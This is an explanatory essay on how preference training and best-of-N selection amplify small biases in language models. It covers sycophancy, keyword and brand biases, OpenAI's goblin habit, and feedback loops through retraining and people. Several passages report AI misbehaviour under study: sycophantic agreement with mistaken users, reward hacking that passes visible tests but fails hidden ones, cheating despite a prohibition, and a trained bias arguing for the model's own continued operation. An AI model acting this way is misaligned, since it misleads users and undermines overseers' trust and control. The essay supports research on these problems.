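To prove this, write the average of *g* under the new policy as the base policy's average of the product *g* × *e*^(β*r*), divided by *Z*. Subtracting the old average of *g* leaves the covariance. The behaviour therefore grows if, among the base policy's responses, it tends to occur in those with a high *e*^(β*r*).

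Every term on the right-hand side refers to the base policy, so a developer could in principle sample from the model before training, score the samples, and predict which habits training will strengthen.

When *g* is either 0 or 1, the rule compares two groups of responses. Write *p*₁ for the share of responses with the behaviour and *p*₀ for the share without it, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the average of *e*^(β*r*) in each group. The change is then

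$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

When a feature starts at 2% and a constant bonus makes β*d* = 3, *m*₁ is 20 times *m*₀. The formula then gives an increase of 27 percentage points, to 29%, which matches the table.

Shapira and colleagues draw attention to the factor *p*₁*p*₀, which is close to zero if the base policy is sure of the facts and hardly ever gives in to a mistaken user. Amplification is then negligible unless β is large, because the bracket grows exponentially with β. For a feature that starts at 2%, the product is below 0.02, but the feature can still reach 75%.

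When optimisation is weak, the exponential is nearly a straight line, so the change is approximately β times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward itself. If there are two groups, the direction of the change then depends only on which group has the higher average reward.

Stronger optimisation can reduce a bias that weaker optimisation increases, because an average of exponentials depends heavily on the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response scores 1, while correcting responses usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose one correcting response in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0. Agreement then has the higher average score, 1 against 0.05. If the base policy agrees 20% of the time, the ideal policy agrees 27% of the time at a β of 0.5. At a β of 2, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh everything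 else, and agreement drops below 1%.

A reward model that prefers corrections on average may still give a few agreeing responses extremely high scores, and strong optimisation will select those responses. Shapira and colleagues plotted score distributions for real prompts and found that they were often lopsided, so this could happen in practice. A developer who measures only average rewards could wrongly predict that optimisation will reduce agreement.

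Best-of-N follows a similar rule. For each response, let *U* be the fraction of the base policy's responses that score no higher. A response wins if the other N − 1 draws all score below it, which happens with probability *U*^(N−1), and it could have been any of the N draws. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by *N* × *U*^(N−1), and the average of a behaviour changes by

$$N\;\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

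With 16 draws, the highest-scoring response becomes 16 times as likely, while a median-scoring one becomes about 2,000 times less likely. These figures are exact, whereas the formula for reinforcement learning relies on an assumption about how well training went.

Best-of-n sampling differs from reinforcement learning in two ways. First, it uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling the reward model doesn't change which response is selected. Second, it limits how often a habit can appear, which reinforcement learning does not. A response must be drawn before it can be selected, so if the base policy shows a habit 2% of the time on some prompt, at least one of 16 draws will show it about 28% of the time, and the selected response cannot show it more often than that.

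### How raters' choices become a reward gap

Optimisation enlarges a difference in reward between two kinds of response. In RLHF, that difference comes from the choices of raters. Shapira and colleagues identify the part of the preference data that produces it. Comparing two agreeing responses, or two correcting ones, says nothing about how agreement scores relative to correction. Only mixed pairs, with one response of each kind, can do that. For each mixed pair, take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, and then average:

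$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here *y*₁ is an agreeing response and *y*₀ a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly and there is unlimited data, *B* equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. Weak optimisation therefore increases agreement when *B* is positive.

The average log-odds can be negative even when the win rate is above 50%. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses are harmless and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth adds something so wrong that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all mixed comparisons. But the tenth response's log-odds are negative enough to outweigh those of the other nine, so *B* is slightly negative and the reward model gives agreement the lower average score. How often raters favour agreement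 is therefore not enough to tell whether training will increase it.

Real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. It assigns each response one number, so it cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shapira and colleagues show that *B* still guarantees a positive reward gap if it is larger than ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is one percentage point, *B* has to exceed 0.11. A consistent 53% preference, which has log-odds of 0.12, would only just exceed that. The guarantee fails when the fit is poor. In one of their examples, with four possible responses, *B* is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07.

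Each prompt has its own *B*. Raters who like answers that support the user may produce a positive *B* both for a user who thinks a policy works and for one who thinks it fails. Preference data that covers both sides of every debate equally can therefore still teach a reward model to favour agreement.

Raters might favour agreement out of politeness or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the effect of shared mistakes is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, and that using independent raters would produce less sycophantic models.

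Real preference data is skewed in other ways too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 training pairs. Annotators chose a response with lists or similar formatting over one without it 65.5% of the time, and a response with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time. If the 54.4% reflected only a taste for jargon, the ideal policy at a β of 10 would multiply the odds of jargon by about six.

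Reward models trained on this data showed a stronger bias than the annotators had. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to change mainly one feature, and found that the reward models scored the formatted version higher 89.5% of the time. For jargon and for vague language, the models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges on more than half of the rewritten pairs. Across five features, the amount of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) but clearly positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

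Part of the increase from 65.5% to 89.5% may again come from the likeliest-label effect. The second figure counts only which response scored higher, so a reward model that gave lists a small but consistent bonus would score the list higher nearly every time. The two figures also come from different kinds of pairs, and the human judges favoured formatting almost as much as the models did. The results for jargon and vagueness are harder to dismiss, because there the models' preferences were the opposite of the humans'.

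Biases grow similarly in fully trained policies. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), the preferred responses in a summarisation dataset were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but after RLHF the model's outputs were much longer than either. A slight preference for copying from the source text also became much stronger. Scoring outputs with several reward models instead of one did not prevent this, because they had all learned the same associations from the same data.

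*Verbalized Sampling* finds that annotators systematically favour text that sounds typical, as cognitive psychology would predict, and argues that this preference is a major reason chatbots' answers become so alike after post-training.

### A test on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues checked whether the reward gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They added a sign of the user's mistaken belief to factual questions. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In another, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They scored them all with publicly available reward models of three designs, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

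On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The figure was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a separate model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The others were the majority, so the reward model made the chatbot more truthful on most questions.

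This supports the central prediction, because the responses used to measure the gap came from different models than the one whose behaviour changed. A version of the same chatbot that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one, but this result is less informative because it combines the two groups of prompts.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the 30–40% figure. They produced the two sets of responses by instructing the generating model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. They did not control for length or tone, and the supportive responses may also have sounded warmer or more confident. A reward model that gives confident responses higher scores would then appear to favour agreement. The open reward models they tested are also smaller than many that companies use, so the share of affected prompts in commercial systems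 could be quite different.

### Biases that accompany quality

In the cases so far, the raters have slightly favoured the unwanted feature. The covariance rule also applies when they don't. The feature and the reward only need to be correlated among the base policy's responses, and this can happen because both are correlated with something else.

Suppose a model mentions a certain brand in 20% of its answers to some type of question, perhaps because it learned the subject partly from well-written marketing material. Suppose also that those answers are better on average by one point of reward, and that the reward model measures quality perfectly and gives no credit for the brand. At a β of 1, if the scores are otherwise similarly spread, optimisation raises the brand's share to 40%, even though no rater wanted the increase or made a mistake.

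*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) sets out to demonstrate this mechanism, which depends on two ordinary features of RLHF. A preference label records which response is better but not why. The responses being compared also usually come from the model in training, so its tendencies determine which options the raters see.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between bias and quality by fine-tuning a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that its helpful and safe answers tended to contain the word "AI", while its answers without the word tended to be unhelpful or harmful. They then ran a normal RLHF pipeline, in which the model wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts and another model, GPT-4.1, ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst responses to each prompt formed a preference pair. Only the higher-ranked response contained "AI"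 in 41% of the pairs, and only the lower-ranked one did in 0.12%.

The judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the response without "AI" 79% of the time when two responses had similar content. People behaved similarly. Twenty participants picked the best and worst of four responses for about a thousand prompts. The keyword appeared only in the best response in 36% of cases, and only in the worst in 1.3%.

A reward model trained on these pairs had nevertheless learned to reward the keyword itself. Given pairs of responses that differed mainly in the keyword, it scored the version with "AI" higher 77% of the time, by an average of 0.6 points. The reinforcement learning used a penalty weight of only 0.001 (β = 1,000). With these values, the optimal policy almost always includes the keyword.

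The results of the main experiments are as follows. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step.

| Link between keyword and quality | Method | Keyword rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | PPO or DPO | 19% | 100% |
| Strong | Best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Strong, on all types of prompt | Best of 16 | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Strong, with Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model | Best of 16 | 24.4% | 78.2% |
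| Weak | Best of 16 | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Negligible | Best of 16 | no increase | |

The last two rows show that the growth required a link between the keyword and quality, as the covariance rule predicts, and that a small link was enough. In the weak version, responses with the keyword were only slightly better than the others, and the rate still tripled. In the negligible version, quality was about equal, responses with the unnecessary keyword lost a little more often than they won, and the rate did not rise.

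Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine biases besides the harmless keyword, and all nine became more frequent. These biases included claims that one sex is superior, promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, and arguments for the model's own continued operation. The keyword bias also grew when the prompts came from three other datasets.

### Unbiased reward models and clean policies

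Two things could have caused the experiment's result. The reward model had learned to give higher scores to answers containing the keyword, and the policy's better answers also contained it. Hahm and colleagues separated these two causes.

To remove the first cause, they used four independent reward models that had never seen the skewed data. On matched pairs, these models scored the response without the keyword higher 70–87% of the time, yet selecting the best of N responses still increased the keyword rate. With content held roughly equal, the keyword lowered a response's score from one of the models, Skywork-Reward, by about 4.5 points. But among the responses the policy produced, those with the keyword scored about 31 points higher because the others were so poor. The penalty for the keyword was too small to offset this difference in quality.

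A reward model can therefore pass a careful test for a bias, and even tend to penalise it, but still strengthen the bias when a developer uses the model to select responses.

To remove the second cause, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on general conversations. When they selected responses with one of the independent reward models, the keyword rate fell slightly, which confirms that the models' better answers did not favour the word. They then trained reward models on the skewed preference pairs and used them for reinforcement learning. At the checkpoint with the best quality, the keyword rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama.

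These increases are far smaller than the one from 19% to 100%, but they matter because developers often reuse preference data that someone else's model generated. One model's habit can apparently pass to another through the labels, even if the second model didn't already have it.

A small amount of skewed data may be enough for optimisation to enlarge a bias. Hahm and colleagues took an ordinary preference dataset and mixed in pairs in which only the chosen response contained the keyword, at rates of 0%, 3% and 5%. At 5%, the keyword rate under best-of-N grew about as much as it did with the original skewed dataset. The experiment tested only three proportions and one keyword, so it does not establish a general threshold.

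Hahm and colleagues call it an open question how much of this happens when no experimenter sets it up. Their strong link is unrealistic, since few developers start from a model whose answers are harmful unless they contain a certain word. Their weak link is closer to ordinary conditions, but they created it deliberately too. There is some reason to expect such links to occur naturally. Length, lists and technical terms all accompany good answers to some extent. Hahm and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reward models trained only to prefer true statements had a political leaning. Nobody has yet measured how many such links a typical base policy contains or how strong they are.

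### Remedies and their cost in quality

If a bias is correlated with quality, a method that suppresses the bias may also limit the improvement that training is meant to produce. Hahm and colleagues tested several existing methods and found that each had this effect.

One was iterative RLHF, in which developers collect new preference data from the optimised model, add it to the old data, train a new reward model and run reinforcement learning again from the initial policy. The keyword rate rose about as fast as before for three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. It slowed because nearly every response contained the keyword after the first rounds, so both responses in most of the new pairs did too, and a reward model cannot learn from such pairs to prefer the word. Pairs in which both responses contained it rose from 3% of the data to 65%, while pairs in which only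 the chosen response contained it fell from 41% to 17%. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

They also tested three existing types of reward model designed to resist misleading features. InfoRM limits how much information about a response the reward model can use. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds artificial pairs that use responses to other prompts, so that general features of the chosen responses also occur among the rejected ones. The table shows the results of reinforcement learning. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's response to the initial model's.

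| Reward model | Highest keyword rate | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

WARM did not protect against the bias, which fits the earlier finding about groups of reward models. Averaging removes errors on which the models differ, but here they all made the same error. The other two methods roughly halved the growth in the keyword rate but considerably reduced quality. Under best-of-N, the bias grew almost identically with all three.

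Some of this loss comes from the experiment's design. The initial policy rarely produced a good answer without the keyword, so the data contained hardly any examples of what the developers would have wanted. If the link between the keyword and good answers were weaker, more good answers would lack the keyword, and a method that found and rewarded them might lose less. Hahm and colleagues did not test the remedies in that setting.

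The problem was also difficult to detect. Hahm and colleagues reasoned that a model of this kind produces two distinct clusters of responses to the same prompt, one with high rewards and one with low. Their test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and 2 of 200 for a normal one. However, the test was wrong more often than right when used to find the individual prompts that set off the behaviour, because good and bad answers can form separate clusters without any bias.

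Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop sycophantic agreement from growing, but they have not tried it in training. Penalising a bias directly can have side effects. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a small Llama model, its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. These side effects did not appear when they trained the model without the penalty.

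## How a bias spreads beyond the place where it was learned

A model that learns a bias under one set of conditions can show it under others. A later model trained on its outputs can learn the bias too. People who see the model's judgements often enough can also pick it up. The goblin habit at OpenAI probably spread in the first two ways.

### The goblin case

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI found the 175% rise in "goblin" mentioned at the start and a 52% rise in "gremlin", but neither seemed especially alarming at the time.

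The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Many of the mentions were in responses to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality setting. This setting used a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message) to tell the model to be a playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

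These figures alone don't show that training caused the habit, because the prompt includes a request for whimsy and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more often. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Differences between users cannot explain this result, since the compared outputs answered the same task.

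The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI found that during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The absolute rates could still be far apart. If mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of responses with the prompt, for example, they might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

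OpenAI inferred from these measurements that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy personality to the rest of the model. That is the most natural reading, but another reward or dataset in the same training run could also have raised both rates. A run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this directly, but OpenAI did not report one.

OpenAI also inferred a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often, developers reuse its responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. The company confirmed one step of this loop when it searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. How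 much the fine-tuning examples contributed to the habit is unknown.

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, but it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. The habit may have reached GPT-5.5 through the reused examples, the same faulty reward, or both. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning the creatures to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool.

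### Why some habits stay local

The goblin case prompted a controlled experiment on smaller models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to show one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, flattering the user, reasoning briefly, or reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They trained a separate copy of each model for every combination of behaviour and system prompt, using 15 prompts, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. They then tested each copy under its own training prompt and under the others.

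Some behaviours spread almost completely. The table shows the results when the training prompt was simply "You are a helpful assistant".

| Behaviour | Model | Rate under the training prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Goblins | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Reward hacking | Qwen3-4B | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Reward hacking | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 87.1% |

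When the training prompt described a playful mentor instead, the references to goblins mostly did not spread beyond that prompt. Their rate under it was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average elsewhere.

To explain the difference, Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when nobody tells it to be anything else, and that this persona also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default would then change the persona and so affect behaviour in all contexts, while training under an unusual prompt would mostly change the response to that prompt.

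To test this, they averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and measured how far each average was from the default prompt's. The further a prompt's average was from the default before training, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They caution that the distance predicts which prompts will produce narrower habits, but not how far a particular habit will spread.

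This correlation could have another cause, so the researchers also changed the distance directly. Before teaching the model any of the behaviours, they trained it to respond to ordinary web text under the playful-mentor prompt as it would by default. The gap between the training prompt and the others then shrank from 26.0 to 5.6 points for sycophancy and from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking. For goblins it shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3, so closeness to the default explains some behaviours much better than others.

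Earlier training can have a similar effect by accident. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins under the default prompt, then taught it sycophancy under other prompts, the gap for sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points, even though the two behaviours are unrelated. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a habit that would stay local in a fresh model might spread more widely in them.

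OpenAI found that mentions of goblins spread beyond its Nerdy prompt, while Zhao and colleagues found that they hardly spread beyond the playful-mentor prompt. The two results are compatible because OpenAI compared relative increases and Zhao and colleagues compared absolute rates. In absolute terms, OpenAI's goblin mentions were also heavily concentrated under the Nerdy prompt, but ChatGPT produces so many responses that users can notice even a low rate of goblin mentions elsewhere.

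Developers can limit this spread by penalising any change, during training, in the model's responses under the default prompt. This penalty reduced the goblin rate under other prompts to about 4–6%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, ordinary training led the model to cheat in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. The penalty reduced both rates to 0.2% or less, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy. Developers can use this method without knowing what the unwanted habit is. However, the results come from two fairly small models and from contexts that consisted of a fixed system prompt.

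### When models learn from earlier models

A bias can also pass from one model to the next through training data, even data that has nothing to do with the biased trait. Whether it grows over several generations depends on how much each model amplifies it and how much fresh data each one receives. The following formula is only an illustration:

$$b_{t+1} = (1-m)\,g\,b_t + m\,b_0$$

Here *b*₀ is the original bias and *b*ₜ is the bias after *t* rounds of retraining. A share *m* of each new training set is fresh data, which carries the original bias, and the rest comes from the latest model. The gain *g* is the factor by which each round enlarges the bias in the model-written part. If (1 − *m*)*g* is below 1, the bias settles at

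$$b^* = \frac{m\,b_0}{1-(1-m)\,g}$$

Otherwise it grows until it saturates, for instance because every response already shows it. The table sets the original bias to 1.

| Gain *g* | Fresh share *m* | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.21 | 1.88 | 2.42 | 3.33 |
| 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.27 | 2.89 | 7.05 | saturates |
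| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

With a gain of 1.3, the bias settles only if more than about 23% of the data is fresh. The first three rows are similar after one round, so a developer who measured the bias only once could easily fail to see whether it will settle or keep growing. Developers may not know *m* either, since text on the web is rarely labeled as written by a model or a person.

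The formula's weakest assumption is that the gain stays constant. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), an early analysis of the problem, instead assumes that a model's bias exceeds that of its training data by at most a fixed amount δ, however biased the data already is. In the notation used here, the data's bias then settles no higher than *b*₀ + (1 − *m*)δ/*m*, and the model adds at most another δ, so the total increase is at most δ/*m*. Under this assumption, any steady supply of human labels keeps the bias from growing without limit. If people label 20% of the new examples, the bias can grow by at most 5δ over any number of rounds, and if they label half, by at most 2δ.

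A model that samples its answers in proportion to accurate probabilities meets the condition with a small δ, but one that always gives its most likely answer may not, for the reason explained earlier using the photographs of cooks. Taori and Hashimoto tested this by retraining three kinds of model on a growing dataset that included the previous models' outputs.

The first was an image classifier, trained on a collection in which half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. Its accuracy improved because the training set had grown tenfold. The classifier gave its most likely answer instead of sampling one, but image classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly tend to behave as if they were sampling.

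The second model labelled the activities and people in photographs. For activities in which 60–80% of the people in the data were women, the average was 70%, but the model predicted women 90% of the time even before any feedback. After 16 rounds of feedback, it predicted women 97% of the time when most of the labels were model-written and 95% when half were. Most of the exaggeration was therefore present before the feedback began. For activities that leaned towards men, the predictions shifted further towards men.

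In the third test, a small language model completed sentences, and Taori and Hashimoto counted the quotation marks, which were a sign of repetitive text. The average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion over 13 rounds when the model sampled its words. It rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the bound allowed, when the model searched for the most likely sentence. The way developers generate a model's outputs therefore affects what later models trained on them learn, as well as what users see.

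Newer experiments train language models on their own writing. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on about 28,000 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then gave the model the first 30 tokens of each biography, had it write the rest, and trained it on the results. They repeated this process for five rounds, and the model wrote about half of the text in each round.

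The bias score measured how unequally the model recognised the professions of men and women from real biographies. It rose from 13.2 to 19.4, an average of about 8% per round. Existing gender associations grew stronger, such as those of nurses with women and professors with men. Meanwhile the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before the usual signs of model collapse appear. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can follow when models train on generated text. The first round supports this conclusion, since the gap rose by 2.7 points while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed. The later rounds are less convincing, because the MMLU score eventually fell from 42% to 32%. The improvement in perplexity is also weaker evidence against collapse than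 it seems, because they measured it on each round's own training data, and text that a model generated may be easier for it to predict.

The gap grew less steadily in two variations. When each round restarted from the same earlier checkpoint, so that changes to the model itself could not build up, the gap jumped to 17.5 in the first round and then fluctuated, ending at 17.9. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, and kept training without restarts, the gap reached 18.8 in the second round but was back at 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored no better than chance on MMLU, so the fall may reflect lost ability more than greater fairness. The study covers only one small model and one dataset. It also cites work in which keeping enough human data in training prevented or weakened model collapse.

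### Loops that pass through people

People can pick up a bias from a model and carry it into decisions that don't involve AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in stages. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers gave that response 65.3% of the time.

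The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on almost entirely correct labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", its own bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because random labels make every set of faces ambiguous and the network always chooses the most likely label.

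Fifty new participants then worked with the network. They judged each set of faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Beforehand, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the experiment, 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", rising from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's judgement of each set, so they had learned the bias and were not merely copying individual answers.

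The bias did not grow when people took the network's place. Participants who learned from the first group's answers said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as that group. Among participants who then worked with these answers, the rate hardly changed, going from 50.6% to 51.5%. Part of the difference between the effects of human and network answers came from what people believed about their partner. In further versions of the experiment, participants who saw the network's answers but thought a person had given them said "more sad" 55.3% of the time by the last block, and those who saw human answers labeled as AI did so 54.6% of the time.

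Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants had to pick which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long such effects last, and they never trained another network on the second group's answers, so the loop ran only once.

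Hiring is a more practical test, because employers often rely on people to catch a model's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. In the experiment itself, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people received a series of job descriptions, each with five résumés, and chose three candidates to interview for each job. Two of the candidates were White men, two were equally qualified men of another race, and the fifth was unqualified, to help hide the purpose of the study. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one group.

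The experimenters simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control the level of bias. The moderate level matched the average racial bias of three real language models in a résumé-screening test. These are the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
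| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Never favoured White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants adopted a moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly, in either direction, and resisted an extreme one only slightly. Even those who called the recommendations poor often followed them. Taking a test of unconscious associations first seemed to shift choices about 13% away from racial stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues used invented résumés and online participants, so real recruiters may behave differently.

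Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue from this experiment that biased decisions flow back into the text and feedback on which developers train the next model, so that biases compound from one generation to the next. The hiring study supports only the first step. Nobody has followed a bias from a deployed model through people's decisions into a later model. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also report that many biases are stronger in newer models, but changes in training methods could also explain this.

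### When a loop weakens a bias

A loop through people amplifies a bias if the model's gain, multiplied by the share of its bias that people adopt, is greater than one. In the experiment with faces, the network enlarged the original bias about fivefold, from 3.1 to 15.3 points above an even split. The next group of people adopted about 40% of that on average, so one trip around the loop roughly doubled the bias. If the network had enlarged the bias by only 30%, the same trip would have cut it nearly in half. People also learn from many other sources, which act like fresh data in the retraining formula.

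The same process can also spread accuracy. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what percentage of a field of moving dots was travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points shifted participants' estimates by only about 2 points after 30 trials. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Relative to each participant's starting point, the two effects were about equally large, but participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

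An independent source of judgement can also reduce a bias when several models work together. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked systems of language models to predict whether students would pass a course, and gave some of the models a hidden instruction to favour one sex. They measured the effect as the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate plus the rise in the other group's. They then added a conventional statistical predictor, and another language model settled any disagreement between it and the predicting language model. Adding the statistical predictor cut the effect of one biased predicting model by 74% on average when the instruction favoured women.

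This safeguard was weaker when all the language models had the hidden instruction, including the one that settled disagreements. With Gemini 3, the combined effect was 0.366, almost twice the 0.188 obtained by adding up the effects of biasing each model separately. The combined effect exceeded the sum for only two of the five language models tested, although Wu and colleagues describe this as a general pattern. For the other three, it was smaller than the sum, so the biases partly overlapped.

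## Why no single training example shows the bias

Once OpenAI suspected the word "goblin", it could find the examples that contained it by searching its fine-tuning data. Many unwanted habits have no such feature to search for. A training signal is concentrated if a fairly small set of examples causes most of a behaviour, so that deleting those examples removes most of it. A signal is diffuse if each example contributes only a little, so that no small set causes most of the behaviour.

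### Counting finds what reading misses

Suppose one response in each preference pair has a feature the other lacks, and raters pick the response with it 51% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody could see this bias in a single pair, but the skew outgrows the noise as the number of pairs increases, as it did with the votes for the warmer answer.

The standard error of the win rate (its typical chance variation) over *n* pairs is 0.5/√*n*, so a one-point skew is 0.02√*n* standard errors from an even split.

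| Pairs | Standard error, in percentage points | Distance of 51% from 50%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 6.3 |

A deviation of at least two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, occurs by chance about 5% of the time. A deviation of 6.3 standard errors occurs by chance less than once in a billion tries, so a developer who counts the right feature in a large dataset will easily find the skew.

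A developer who doesn't know which feature to test has to test many. With a million candidates, about 50,000 harmless ones would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. To keep the risk of even one false alarm at 5%, the developer has to divide the threshold for each test by a million, which raises it to about 5.4 standard errors. A feature that wins 51% of the time reaches that level at around 74,000 pairs, about eight times as many as when it is tested alone.

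So the statistics are not the main obstacle, at least for large datasets. But only pairs whose responses differ in the feature count towards the total, and for a rare feature these may be a few per cent of the data. Many harmless features will also pass the test, because good answers differ from bad ones in length, vocabulary and much else. And the test can find the right feature only if it is on the list of candidates.

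### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

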